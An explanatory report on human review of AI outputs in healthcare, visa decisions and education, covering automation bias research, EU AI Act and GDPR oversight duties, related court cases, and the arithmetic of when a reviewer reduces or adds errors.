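# Human-in-the-loop requirements for AI in healthcare, diplomacy and education: what they ask for and where they fail

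## What is a human in the loop, and what is that person for?

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes effect only after a person has acted on it. This reviewer accepts, changes or rejects the output. Hospitals, schools and government offices use the arrangement where software informs decisions about people, and some laws require this or a related kind of human oversight. The EU AI Act, for example, requires human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk.

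Whether a person who can disagree with a machine is in the loop depends on what happens if that person does nothing. This applies to a radiologist who opens a screening mammogram that software has read as probably benign, a consular officer who opens a visa application with a flag marking the applicant as high risk, and a teacher who opens an essay for which a language model has proposed 14 marks out of 20.

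### Four arrangements

A human is in the loop if nothing happens until the radiologist signs, the officer decides or the teacher enters the mark. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Under full automation, the system acts and nobody watches.

"Human in command" means human authority over the system as a whole. *AI Ethics Guidelines*, ERA Portal Austria's summary of an EU expert group's advice on trustworthy AI, lists it with the other two forms of human involvement. datacraft's *Human oversight* paraphrases the EU definition: people oversee the system and its implications, and can decide when and how to use it.

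| | Mammogram | Visa file | Essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A radiologist signs every report | An officer grants or refuses every application | A teacher enters every mark |
| Human on the loop | The software clears low-scoring scans; a radiologist watches and can pull one back | The system issues visas to unflagged applicants; an officer watches and can stop one | Marks go out overnight; a teacher sees the list and can withdraw one |
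| Human in command | The head of screening decides which scans the software may read | The ministry decides which consulates use the flag | The school allows the tool for practice essays and bars it from exams |
| Full automation | The result goes straight to the patient | The flag alone refuses the visa | The mark goes straight on the record |

The software is the same in every row and only the workflow differs, so one office can run several workflows at once. A consulate might issue visas automatically to applicants who aren't flagged and send the flagged files to an officer. The officer is then in the loop only for flagged applicants, and a forged passport that raises no flag gets no human review.

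The term "human in the loop" has no settled definition. In the law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count anyone who takes part in a particular decision made with an algorithm, including people others would place "on the loop". They also show that who counts depends heavily on what the loop includes. If operating a lift only means moving the cabin up and down, no human has been in the loop since lift attendants left, but if it includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. Similarly, the visa officer is in the loop for granting or refusing visas, but not for deciding which files need close scrutiny, because they are flagged before she sees them.

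Not every AI system needs a person in the loop. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim of the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrast a customer chatbot that points people to the right form with one that approves refunds. Having a person review the first chatbot's answers would cancel out the time it saves, so periodic checks are enough. Human review makes more sense for the second because its decisions involve money.

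### What the reviewer is for

Rules that put a person in the loop seldom specify what that person should accomplish. Crootof and colleagues identify nine possible roles, including slowing a process down and preserving a job. Five purposes matter most for doctors, diplomats and teachers.

The obvious purpose of a human in the loop is to catch errors, as when a radiologist overrules software that classifies a malignant mass as benign. Another is to handle exceptions, where the output may be right for most people but wrong for this one. For example, a program may estimate the risk of an operation on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse a transfusion, and a physician who knows about the refusal will adjust the estimate.

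A reviewer may also be there so that somebody answers for the decision, or to give the affected person a human hearing. An essay on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, argues that courts and other bureaucracies hold so much power that they owe litigants the chance to plead before someone who can understand from the inside what it is like to go to prison or lose benefits. Another purpose is legitimacy. Those subject to a decision may accept it more readily if a person can explain it and take questions about it, although psychologists dispute how often such explanations are rationalisations after the fact.

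Only the first two purposes aim at better decisions in the narrow sense. A legislator may want the others even if they make decisions somewhat less accurate. The choice of purpose also determines who should do the job. Dinstein and Kim want someone who knows the subject matter if the purpose is accuracy, and someone who knows the rules if it is legal compliance.

A human reviewer can take responsibility for a decision and still fail to catch its errors, as happened in Michigan. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, charged those who did not reply and began to garnish their wages and tax refunds. A later audit, cited by Crootof and colleagues, found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. The two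 groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the gap does not reliably measure the effect of review. In the reviewed cases, an official had looked at the evidence and could in principle answer for the decision, yet many wrong accusations still got through. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud, which ensures that someone can answer for each accusation but does not ensure that the accusations are true.

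A human in the loop can also catch the software's errors but fail to give the people affected a hearing. A radiologist who catches every cancer that the software misses still gives most of her patients no hearing, because they never meet her.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite evidence to the contrary. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice, as when the radiologist sees a suspicious mass but dismisses it because the system labelled it "probably benign". In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem the system did not flag. For example, the consular officer approves an application in which the job letter names one employer and the bank statements another.

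The concept of automation bias comes from aviation research of the 1990s, above all the work of the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier. In a 1992 study, Mosier and colleagues put pilots in a simulator with an engine on fire. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of pilots shut down the healthy engine when an automated checklist wrongly told them to, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) then compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions.

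*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment of this design. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge drifting into its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the screen in front of them.

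The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, so we can infer little about radiologists or pilots from the exact rates. Those who had the aid expected it to miss some events, guessing that it announced about 81% of them when it actually announced 94%. They also did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. The aid therefore raised average performance while making its own failures harder to catch, an effect that average results alone would not reveal.

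Why people behave this way is less clear. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of automation bias, in which the person never consults the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person sees it but still defers to the machine. They liken the first to negligence and consider the second a surrender of judgement. Both forms require that the contrary evidence be available to the person. On this account, a reviewer whose workload leaves no time to check is not showing automation bias, and blaming her psychology would miss the cause. Alberdi (2009), writing on alerting tools in health care, distrusts the word "over-reliance" for a similar reason, because it suggests training as the remedy when training does not address every cause.

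Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency: rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, documented people discounting or overriding an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it outperformed them. A teacher who has watched the model give full marks to an essay on the wrong book may ignore its next hundred suggestions, including those that would have corrected her own mistakes. Her overrides, the decisions in which she departs from the model's output, will look like careful checking.

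### Meaningful human control

People debating autonomous weapons recognized early that a person can be in the loop without having much control. A soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on, for example, controls almost nothing. Campaigners and diplomats therefore asked for "meaningful human control", and the phrase gained wide support before anyone had defined it precisely.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of that mechanism and derive two necessary conditions for such control.

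The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them, so that its output would have been different if those reasons or facts had been different. Their example of failure is an image classifier that apparently told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but was found to depend on the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A visa flag could fail in the same way. The officer's proper reason to refuse might be a forged document, while the flag responds to the applicant's home district because past refusals cluster there. The flag may often be right, but it would still appear if the document were genuine.

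The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who properly understood it, both technically and morally. A drunk driver, for example, has little control at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. With machines, the responsible person may not be the one at the controls. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. According to Crootof and colleagues, the captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let different stations take over the steering without noticing. The Navy charged him with homicide. Because he did not understand what manual mode did, the tracing condition requires looking further back, to the people who designed the system and put it on the ship.

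Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude from this that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make that check possible. A radiologist who signs reports, for example, would need some way to learn which kinds of scan the software fails on.

Neither condition mentions a reviewer, and a system can fail both even with a reviewer on every case. It could also satisfy both with nobody in the loop, provided that it tracked the reasons of, say, the legislators who authorised it and someone upstream understood it. The conditions do not settle the moral dispute over whose reasons are relevant. Their proponents also concede that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad ends, so a flag that faithfully applied an unjust visa rule could satisfy both conditions.

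### Presence, ability and effect

A working reviewer is there (presence), could change the outcome (ability), and does change it when it is wrong (effect).

A person can be in the loop without being able to intervene. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Formal power is not enough either. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that a person can intervene only with both the understanding to recognise when action is needed and the control to carry it out. For example, a teacher who has full authority over an essay's mark but no time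 to read the essay lacks the understanding.

A reviewer who can change outcomes but doesn't is harder to spot from outside. In Durham, an algorithm called HART scored suspects' risk of reoffending, while police officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation. EDPS reports that the officers frequently followed the score. This raises the suspicion that their oversight was nominal, meaning that it existed on record but could not, or in practice did not, change outcomes. Following the score doesn't prove this, however, since the score may frequently have been right.

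To settle such a suspicion, somebody has to know which outputs were wrong. They can then calculate the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false-correction rate, which is the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Neither rate can be calculated from records of agreement alone. A log showing that a teacher accepted 95 of 100 suggested marks would look the same whether she found the five that were wrong or changed five at random without checking any.

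## What do laws require the human reviewer to be able to do?

European law regulates human review in two ways. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the companies that build high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. Data protection law gives rights to the person affected by a decision, and those rights depend on whether a human really made it. Someone refused a visa after a computer flagged their application could rely on both laws, and the officer's review may satisfy one but not the other.

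### Article 14: what the provider must make possible

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider, the organisation that develops a high-risk system or places it on the market, to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider must also supply the system in a way that lets those people do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate" (European Commission, *Article 14*, online copy with amendments up to 27 July 2026).

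Reviewers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when it malfunctions. A radiologist, for example, would need to know which kinds of scan the software tends to misread. She would also need some idea of its normal output to notice if it started flagging twice as many scans as last month.

Reviewers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions explicitly. This is an unusual legal requirement because awareness is a state of mind. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a law article on this provision, examines how hard it is to enforce. A provider can put a warning on the screen and a paragraph in the manual, but an inspector has no obvious way to check whether reviewers keep the warning in mind while working. Awareness may not help much either, since Skitka's students knew that their computer aid could fail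 and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. Suppose a visa file arrives with a score of 0.8. The officer needs to know whether the score estimates the probability that the applicant will overstay, ranks them among this month's applicants or measures how closely they match an entry on a watch list, because each would justify a different next step.

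The reviewer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system, "in any particular situation". Most people mean this power when they speak of a human in the loop. The teacher must be able to enter a mark of 11 where the model proposed 14. Software that let her change a mark only when the model's confidence score was low would arguably fall short, because the model's output can be wrong even when that score is high.

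Finally, reviewers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. This matters most for a system that acts by itself, and less for one that marks essays, where stopping it means little more than switching it off before the marks go out.

Article 14 does not generally require a human in the loop. A human on the loop who can reverse a result or halt the run could in principle be enough. The clear exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

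### Article 26: who must staff the review

The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, school or ministry. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A junior clerk who is only allowed to forward the system's recommendation lacks authority, and a senior consul who has never learned what the system's score means lacks training.

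Other duties in Article 26 also affect review. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and stop using it if there is reason to think that even correct use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. It must generally tell people when it uses a system on the high-risk list to make, or help make, decisions about them.

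Under the Act, therefore, the provider makes oversight possible and the deployer supplies the people to do it. Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, and neither article sets a maximum number of cases per hour or a minimum time per case. The provider could create a binding limit by writing one into its instructions, which the deployer must follow. But a provider that wants to sell its software as a way to save time has little reason to do so.

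*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division, concluding that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The point about context seems right to the extent that employers cause reviewers' fatigue and long queues, which providers cannot fix.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also amended the Act to soften its general duty on training. Providers and deployers must support their staff's "AI literacy", meaning their ability to use AI in an informed way, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter wording of Article 26 still covers people assigned to oversee a high-risk system, so a ministry could not answer a complaint about an untrained visa officer by citing the softer duty.

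Neither article explicitly requires the provider or the deployer to show that reviewers catch errors. The provider has to enable oversight and the deployer has to assign suitable people, but neither has to report how often reviewers catch errors or wrongly change correct outputs. The best argument for a stronger duty rests on the word "effectively" in Article 14. A regulator could claim that reviewers who miss most of a system's mistakes are not overseeing it effectively. The regulator would then have to decide how many missed mistakes are too many, because the Act sets no threshold.

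The documents surrounding the Act do not settle this either. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) analysed 37 UK and EU policy documents on AI in public services. The documents call for testing and oversight, but the EU ones let providers make important choices about what to measure and what result is good enough. Reporting expectations also do not consistently cover how cases reach a reviewer.

An experiment in the same paper illustrates how much that omission can matter. Yorke had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable configurations of prompt and output format. The configurations were about equally accurate, at 68.2% to 70.3% agreement with human coders. She then applied the same review rule to all eight, under which an output goes to a person if the model's extracted score is below 0.99. Depending on the configuration,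 the rule would have referred between 0.9% and 41.0% of the outputs, so a technical choice made long before any review can determine how much a reviewer sees. No reviewers took part, so the experiment did not measure how many errors they would have caught.

### Which uses are high-risk

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk under Annex I, which lists EU product safety laws, or Annex III, which lists sensitive uses.

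An AI system's intended use determines whether it is high-risk, so a provider cannot avoid that classification by promising that a person will make the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, address this. Datenrecht.ch's *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen*, a Swiss commentary on the draft, explains that high-risk systems must have human oversight, so its presence cannot be a reason to call a system low-risk.

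Article 6(3) makes an exception for systems on the Annex III list that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence a decision. The exception, outlined in the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *High-risk AI systems*, covers narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work, improvements to finished human work, and checks for patterns in past decisions. It never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate somebody.

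**Healthcare.** Annex I covers most high-risk medical AI. AI is high-risk under this annex if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. Software that reads mammograms would normally qualify. Annex III covers some other health uses, including emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare services. Clinical software is also separately subject to device law.

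**Education.** Annex III covers AI used to admit students, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a student can enter, and monitor tests. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples. A system that proposes grades for work counting towards a final evaluation is high-risk, even though the teacher enters the grade. So is a learning assistant that writes end-of-unit reports, if teachers use them to set end-of-term grades. A program that only averages marks the teacher has already given falls under the exception, and a pronunciation app that no teacher uses for grading is outside Annex III.

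One of the Commission's examples is hard to reconcile with the evidence on automation bias. An AI system that monitors an online exam for signs of cheating is high-risk. But if a human invigilator becomes suspicious first and then asks an AI system to confirm or deny the suspicion, the Commission treats the system as exempt because it improves the result of a completed human activity. At that point the invigilator has only a suspicion, and a report of unusual keystrokes may turn it into a formal investigation. The system is exempt because she became suspicious first, but it may influence her just as much.

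**Visas.** Annex III covers systems that assess the risk posed by people who want to enter a member state, and systems that help authorities examine visa applications. According to the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a system that flags named applicants for further checks is high-risk and cannot use the exception, even if a human makes the final assessment, because the flag influences how the authority treats them. Tools that judge whether documents are authentic or a story is plausible are also high-risk. Tools that only check whether a form is complete, or that translate an interview neutrally, can be exempt.

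**Diplomacy.** Visa work is the only part of a foreign ministry's core work that clearly appears on the Annex III list. INNOQ's *Annex III*, a plain-language summary by a software consultancy, gives the list's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Negotiation and political reporting are not among them, so Articles 14 and 26 do not require anyone to check a language model's summary of a month of embassy cables, even if it leaves out an important one.

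The Act also does not apply to AI systems in so far as they are used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the copy of Article 2 published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This exclusion changes little for negotiation and reporting, which the oversight duties would not have covered anyway, but it matters more for visas. If a consulate sorts applicants with the same watch-list model that an intelligence service runs, the Act should apply to the consular use, which is hard to describe as exclusively national security. But national security and public security are difficult to separate in practice, according to an essay on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, and a terrorism flag on a visa file plausibly belongs to both.

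### When the duties start

Neither article binds anyone yet. The duties for Annex III systems should have applied from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates differ by route:

| Use | Route | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Admission, marks that count, exam monitoring | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Visa risk flags and help with examining applications | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
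| Emergency patient triage | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices that need outside assessment | Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Negotiation support, political reporting | Not listed | No date |

The National Law Review likewise lists education under the earlier date and medical devices among the products under the later one. Article 26 follows the same timetable, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, so hospitals will have to assign staff to oversee device software from August 2028.

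If a provider lawfully placed a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only after a significant change in its design. The cut-off applies to the model as a whole, so a provider can keep selling new copies of an unchanged product. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A foreign ministry that buys a visa tool in 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before Articles 14 and 26 apply, and a private college could use an unchanged marking program indefinitely without being subject to those articles.

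The requirements for medical devices are also uncertain. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection, and the Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. It can limit Article 14 but not Article 26. Device law may therefore determine how a manufacturer designs for oversight, while the AI Act still determines whom the hospital assigns to it.

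### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its rules apply whether or not a system is on a high-risk list. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A visa refusal or a failed exam can easily qualify. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation that includes safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can also demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

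Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations have an incentive to have a person take the decision. In joint guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities warn against fabricating human involvement to avoid the article. Human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

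The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, but it explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

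The court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when agreeing to, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The court was also worried that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant would then have to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank did not know how the score was produced. The agency did know, but would have no duty to her under the rules on automated decisions.

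Even if a bank clerk signs every refusal, the score can still count as the decision. A score that settles nearly every case counts as relied on "strongly", but the court gave no percentage below which a score becomes ordinary advice. As with the Durham police, frequent agreement with the score does not prove that the review was nominal.

### The British test and the Amsterdam drivers

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but it lets the government do so by regulation.

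It also now lets organisations make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in most cases, provided that they inform the person affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and challenge the decision. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A British organisation therefore has less to lose than an EU one from admitting that its decisions are automated.

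The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, described real review in AI guidance that predates the Act. It said reviewers should actively weigh and interpret the recommendation and be able to go against it. They should also consider all the available input data and other factors. The EU guidelines are similar, and neither document sets a minimum time per case.

Courts in Amsterdam applied such standards after Uber closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers claimed that software had dismissed them. Uber replied that staff on a specialist risk team had investigated, and that two of them had to agree before an account was closed. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 that Uber had failed to show that human involvement was much more than symbolic. The staff had worked at a distance, and the drivers had no chance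 to give their side in person. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the appeal court treated a fraud probability score as automated decision-making that the company had to explain.

These rulings bind only the parties, and they concern drivers' access to information and their accounts, not patients, pupils or visa applicants. They are useful because they show what evidence the appeal court expected. Uber could name a team, a procedure and a two-person rule, but it lost because it could not show that these people had affected the decisions.

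### Two hundred files an hour

Suppose a consular system flags visa applications as high risk and proposes to refuse them. One officer has full authority to overrule it. She approves 200 of the proposed refusals an hour, so she spends at most 18 seconds on each file on average.

The system is high-risk under the AI Act even with the reviewer present. Article 14 is mainly about the software. If the screen shows why the system raised the flag, the manual lists the system's known weaknesses and the override button works, the provider has a good case that it has met its obligations. The applicant could reply that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system at this pace, although the provider did not set the pace.

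The ministry did, and Article 26 is the better basis for a complaint. The officer has authority and may be competent and trained, but it is unclear whether the "necessary support" the article requires includes time. On an ordinary reading it should, since a reviewer without time to open the file cannot use her training. No court has ruled on this, because the duty does not apply yet.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, 18 seconds looks too short for anyone to consider all the relevant data in a visa file, including bank statements, a job letter and travel history. If the officer almost never departs from the proposal, SCHUFA strengthens the argument that the flag is the real decision. But SCHUFA is an imperfect fit because it concerned a score that one company sold to another, and the court wanted to close the gap in legal protection between them. Here one ministry holds both the flag and the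 file, so a judge might skip SCHUFA and ask whether the officer's review was real. If it was not, the refusals are unlawful unless an exception applies, most likely legislation that authorises automated refusals with proper safeguards.

A British consulate would have to meet the test of meaningful human involvement. The use of profiling to produce the flag and the speed of the officer's review would both count against it. The Amsterdam court's approach also suggests that the ministry should expect to produce evidence of what the officer did, and a log showing 200 clicks an hour would not help its case.

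The answer could still depend on what the flag indicates. If it marks applications with no signature, the officer can confirm each one in ten seconds, and her involvement may be real. If it predicts that the applicant will overstay, she would have to weigh the applicant's ties to home against the reasons for the score, which she probably could not do in 18 seconds.

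## When does adding a human reviewer reduce errors?

A reviewer corrects some of a model's wrong outputs and makes some of its right ones wrong. Adding a reviewer reduces errors only if the corrections outnumber the new errors, which depends as much on the model as on the reviewer.

### The arithmetic of review

Call the model's error rate e, the reviewer's catch rate c and her false-correction rate s. She leaves a share 1 − c of the wrong outputs uncorrected and turns a share s of the right outputs into errors. The final error rate is therefore:

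e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

Without her it would be e, so review helps only if ec is greater than (1 − e)s.

Suppose a teacher reviewing a model's proposed marks corrects 40% of the wrong ones and changes 3% of the right ones to wrong ones. (These rates are illustrative, not measurements of real teachers.) If she checks 1,000 marks and the model got 10% of them wrong, she corrects 40 of the 100 wrong marks and introduces errors into 27 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 87 wrong marks, so the error rate falls from 10% to 8.7%.

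Now the school buys a better model that gets only 2% of the marks wrong. The same teacher corrects 8 of the 20 wrong marks but wrongly changes about 29 of the 980 right ones. About 41 marks end up wrong, an error rate of 4.1%, which is about twice the model's rate alone.

The teacher is just as careful as before, but with the better model there are fewer errors for her to catch and more correct marks for her to wrongly change. At her rates, review reduces errors only when the model gets more than about 7% of marks wrong. At a 2% error rate, even if she caught all 20 errors, she would wrongly change 29 correct marks. If she kept catching errors at her current rate, she would have to cut her false-correction rate to about 0.8% to avoid adding more errors than she fixed.

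The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose a radiologist has the same rates and the software errs on 2% of scans. If every error she catches is a missed cancer and every error she introduces is an unnecessary recall, then per 1,000 scans she finds 8 cancers the software missed and causes 29 unnecessary recalls. Her review is worth having if a missed cancer is more than about 3.7 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, even though it doubles the number of errors. A reviewer can also lower the error rate and still do harm, for example by fixing 40 trivial errors and introducing 27 serious ones. A hospital therefore needs to know both rates for each kind of error.

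### Sensitivity and readiness to object

A reviewer may catch few of the AI's errors because she can't tell wrong outputs from right ones, or because she can but seldom objects. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people distinguish signals from noise, separates these explanations. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring AI as a signal detection task in which the reviewer looks for cues that something is wrong.

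Suppose each output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. She objects when her suspicion passes a threshold, called the criterion. Her sensitivity, d′, is how much more suspicious wrong outputs look to her than right ones, on average. The standard definition, given in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), measures this difference in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, she cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones.

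If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs, we can calculate d′ from the two rates:

d′ = z(c) − z(s)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the teacher, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.03) is −1.88, so d′ is about 1.6.

If the head teacher now tells her to be more sceptical, her threshold for objecting falls, but she gets no better at telling good marks from bad ones. The table shows what happens as her threshold changes and her sensitivity stays the same.

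| Catch rate | False-correction rate | Final errors, model wrong 10% of the time | Final errors, model wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| 40% | 3% | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| 60% | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 21.6% | 21.4% | 21.6% |

If the reviewer becomes sceptical enough to catch 60% of the errors, the school ends up with more wrong marks than if it had used either model without her. More scepticism makes sense only where the errors she catches are much worse than those she introduces.

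Higher sensitivity helps more. If the teacher had a d′ of 2.5 and still wrongly changed only 3% of the right marks, she would catch 73% of the wrong ones and reduce a 10% error rate to 5.4%. She would need better evidence to reach that sensitivity, such as a marking scheme beside the essay, time to read it, or a list of the kinds of essay the model marks wrongly.

An employer can also change the criterion by accident. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that the design of an AI tool can change how much evidence people demand, even when their overall performance looks the same, and that this happens to experts too. A ministry that compares two designs of a visa tool only by officers' accuracy could miss that one design leads officers to refuse visas on less evidence.

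### Why the catch rate changes

In the worked example, the catch rate stayed at 40% when the model improved. In practice the rate would probably fall, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

Part of this is rational. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how to calculate the best criterion from the observer's sensitivity, the frequency of the signal and how bad each outcome is. By this calculation, if all errors are equally bad, the teacher should catch about 30% of the errors when the model is wrong 10% of the time, but only about 6% when it is wrong 2% of the time, because most of the marks that look suspicious to her are then right. In the second case, her review would reduce the error rate only from 2% to about 1.95%.

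Psychologists have also found that people searching for a target, such as a weapon in X-rayed luggage, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A trial in which a third of the outputs are wrong may therefore overstate the share of errors the same reviewers would catch in everyday use.

The catch rate also depends on which errors the model makes. A smudged scan or an ambiguous sentence can mislead the reviewer for the same reason that it misled the model. The wrong output then looks plausible, so review adds little.

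*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. The study looked at cases where one person disagreed with the AI and measured how often a second person got the answer right, with both people working without the AI's advice. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person wrong, but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person right. The cases the AI got wrong were evidently hard for people too.

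In the same data, people were poor at telling good advice from bad. When the AI contradicted their initial answer, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Treating a switch to the right answer as a hit and a switch to the wrong one as a false alarm gives a d′ of only about 0.4. People accepted some bad advice and rejected a lot of good advice, so neither too much trust nor too much suspicion alone explains their errors.

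Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI assess each case separately, with a second person deciding if they disagree. In a reanalysis of the ten datasets, this method did better than giving people the AI's advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It did worse when the AI was wrong, but better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. It also required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

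### Are people and AI better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each tested people alone, AI alone and the two combined. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a reviewer does.

Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. A hospital that compares its doctors' results before and after they start using an AI could therefore see a real improvement and not notice that the AI alone would have done even better.

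Results varied widely between experiments, and much depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. It fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so adding a person to the AI lowered accuracy by four percentage points. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI, meaning they have higher sensitivity, as the term is used above.

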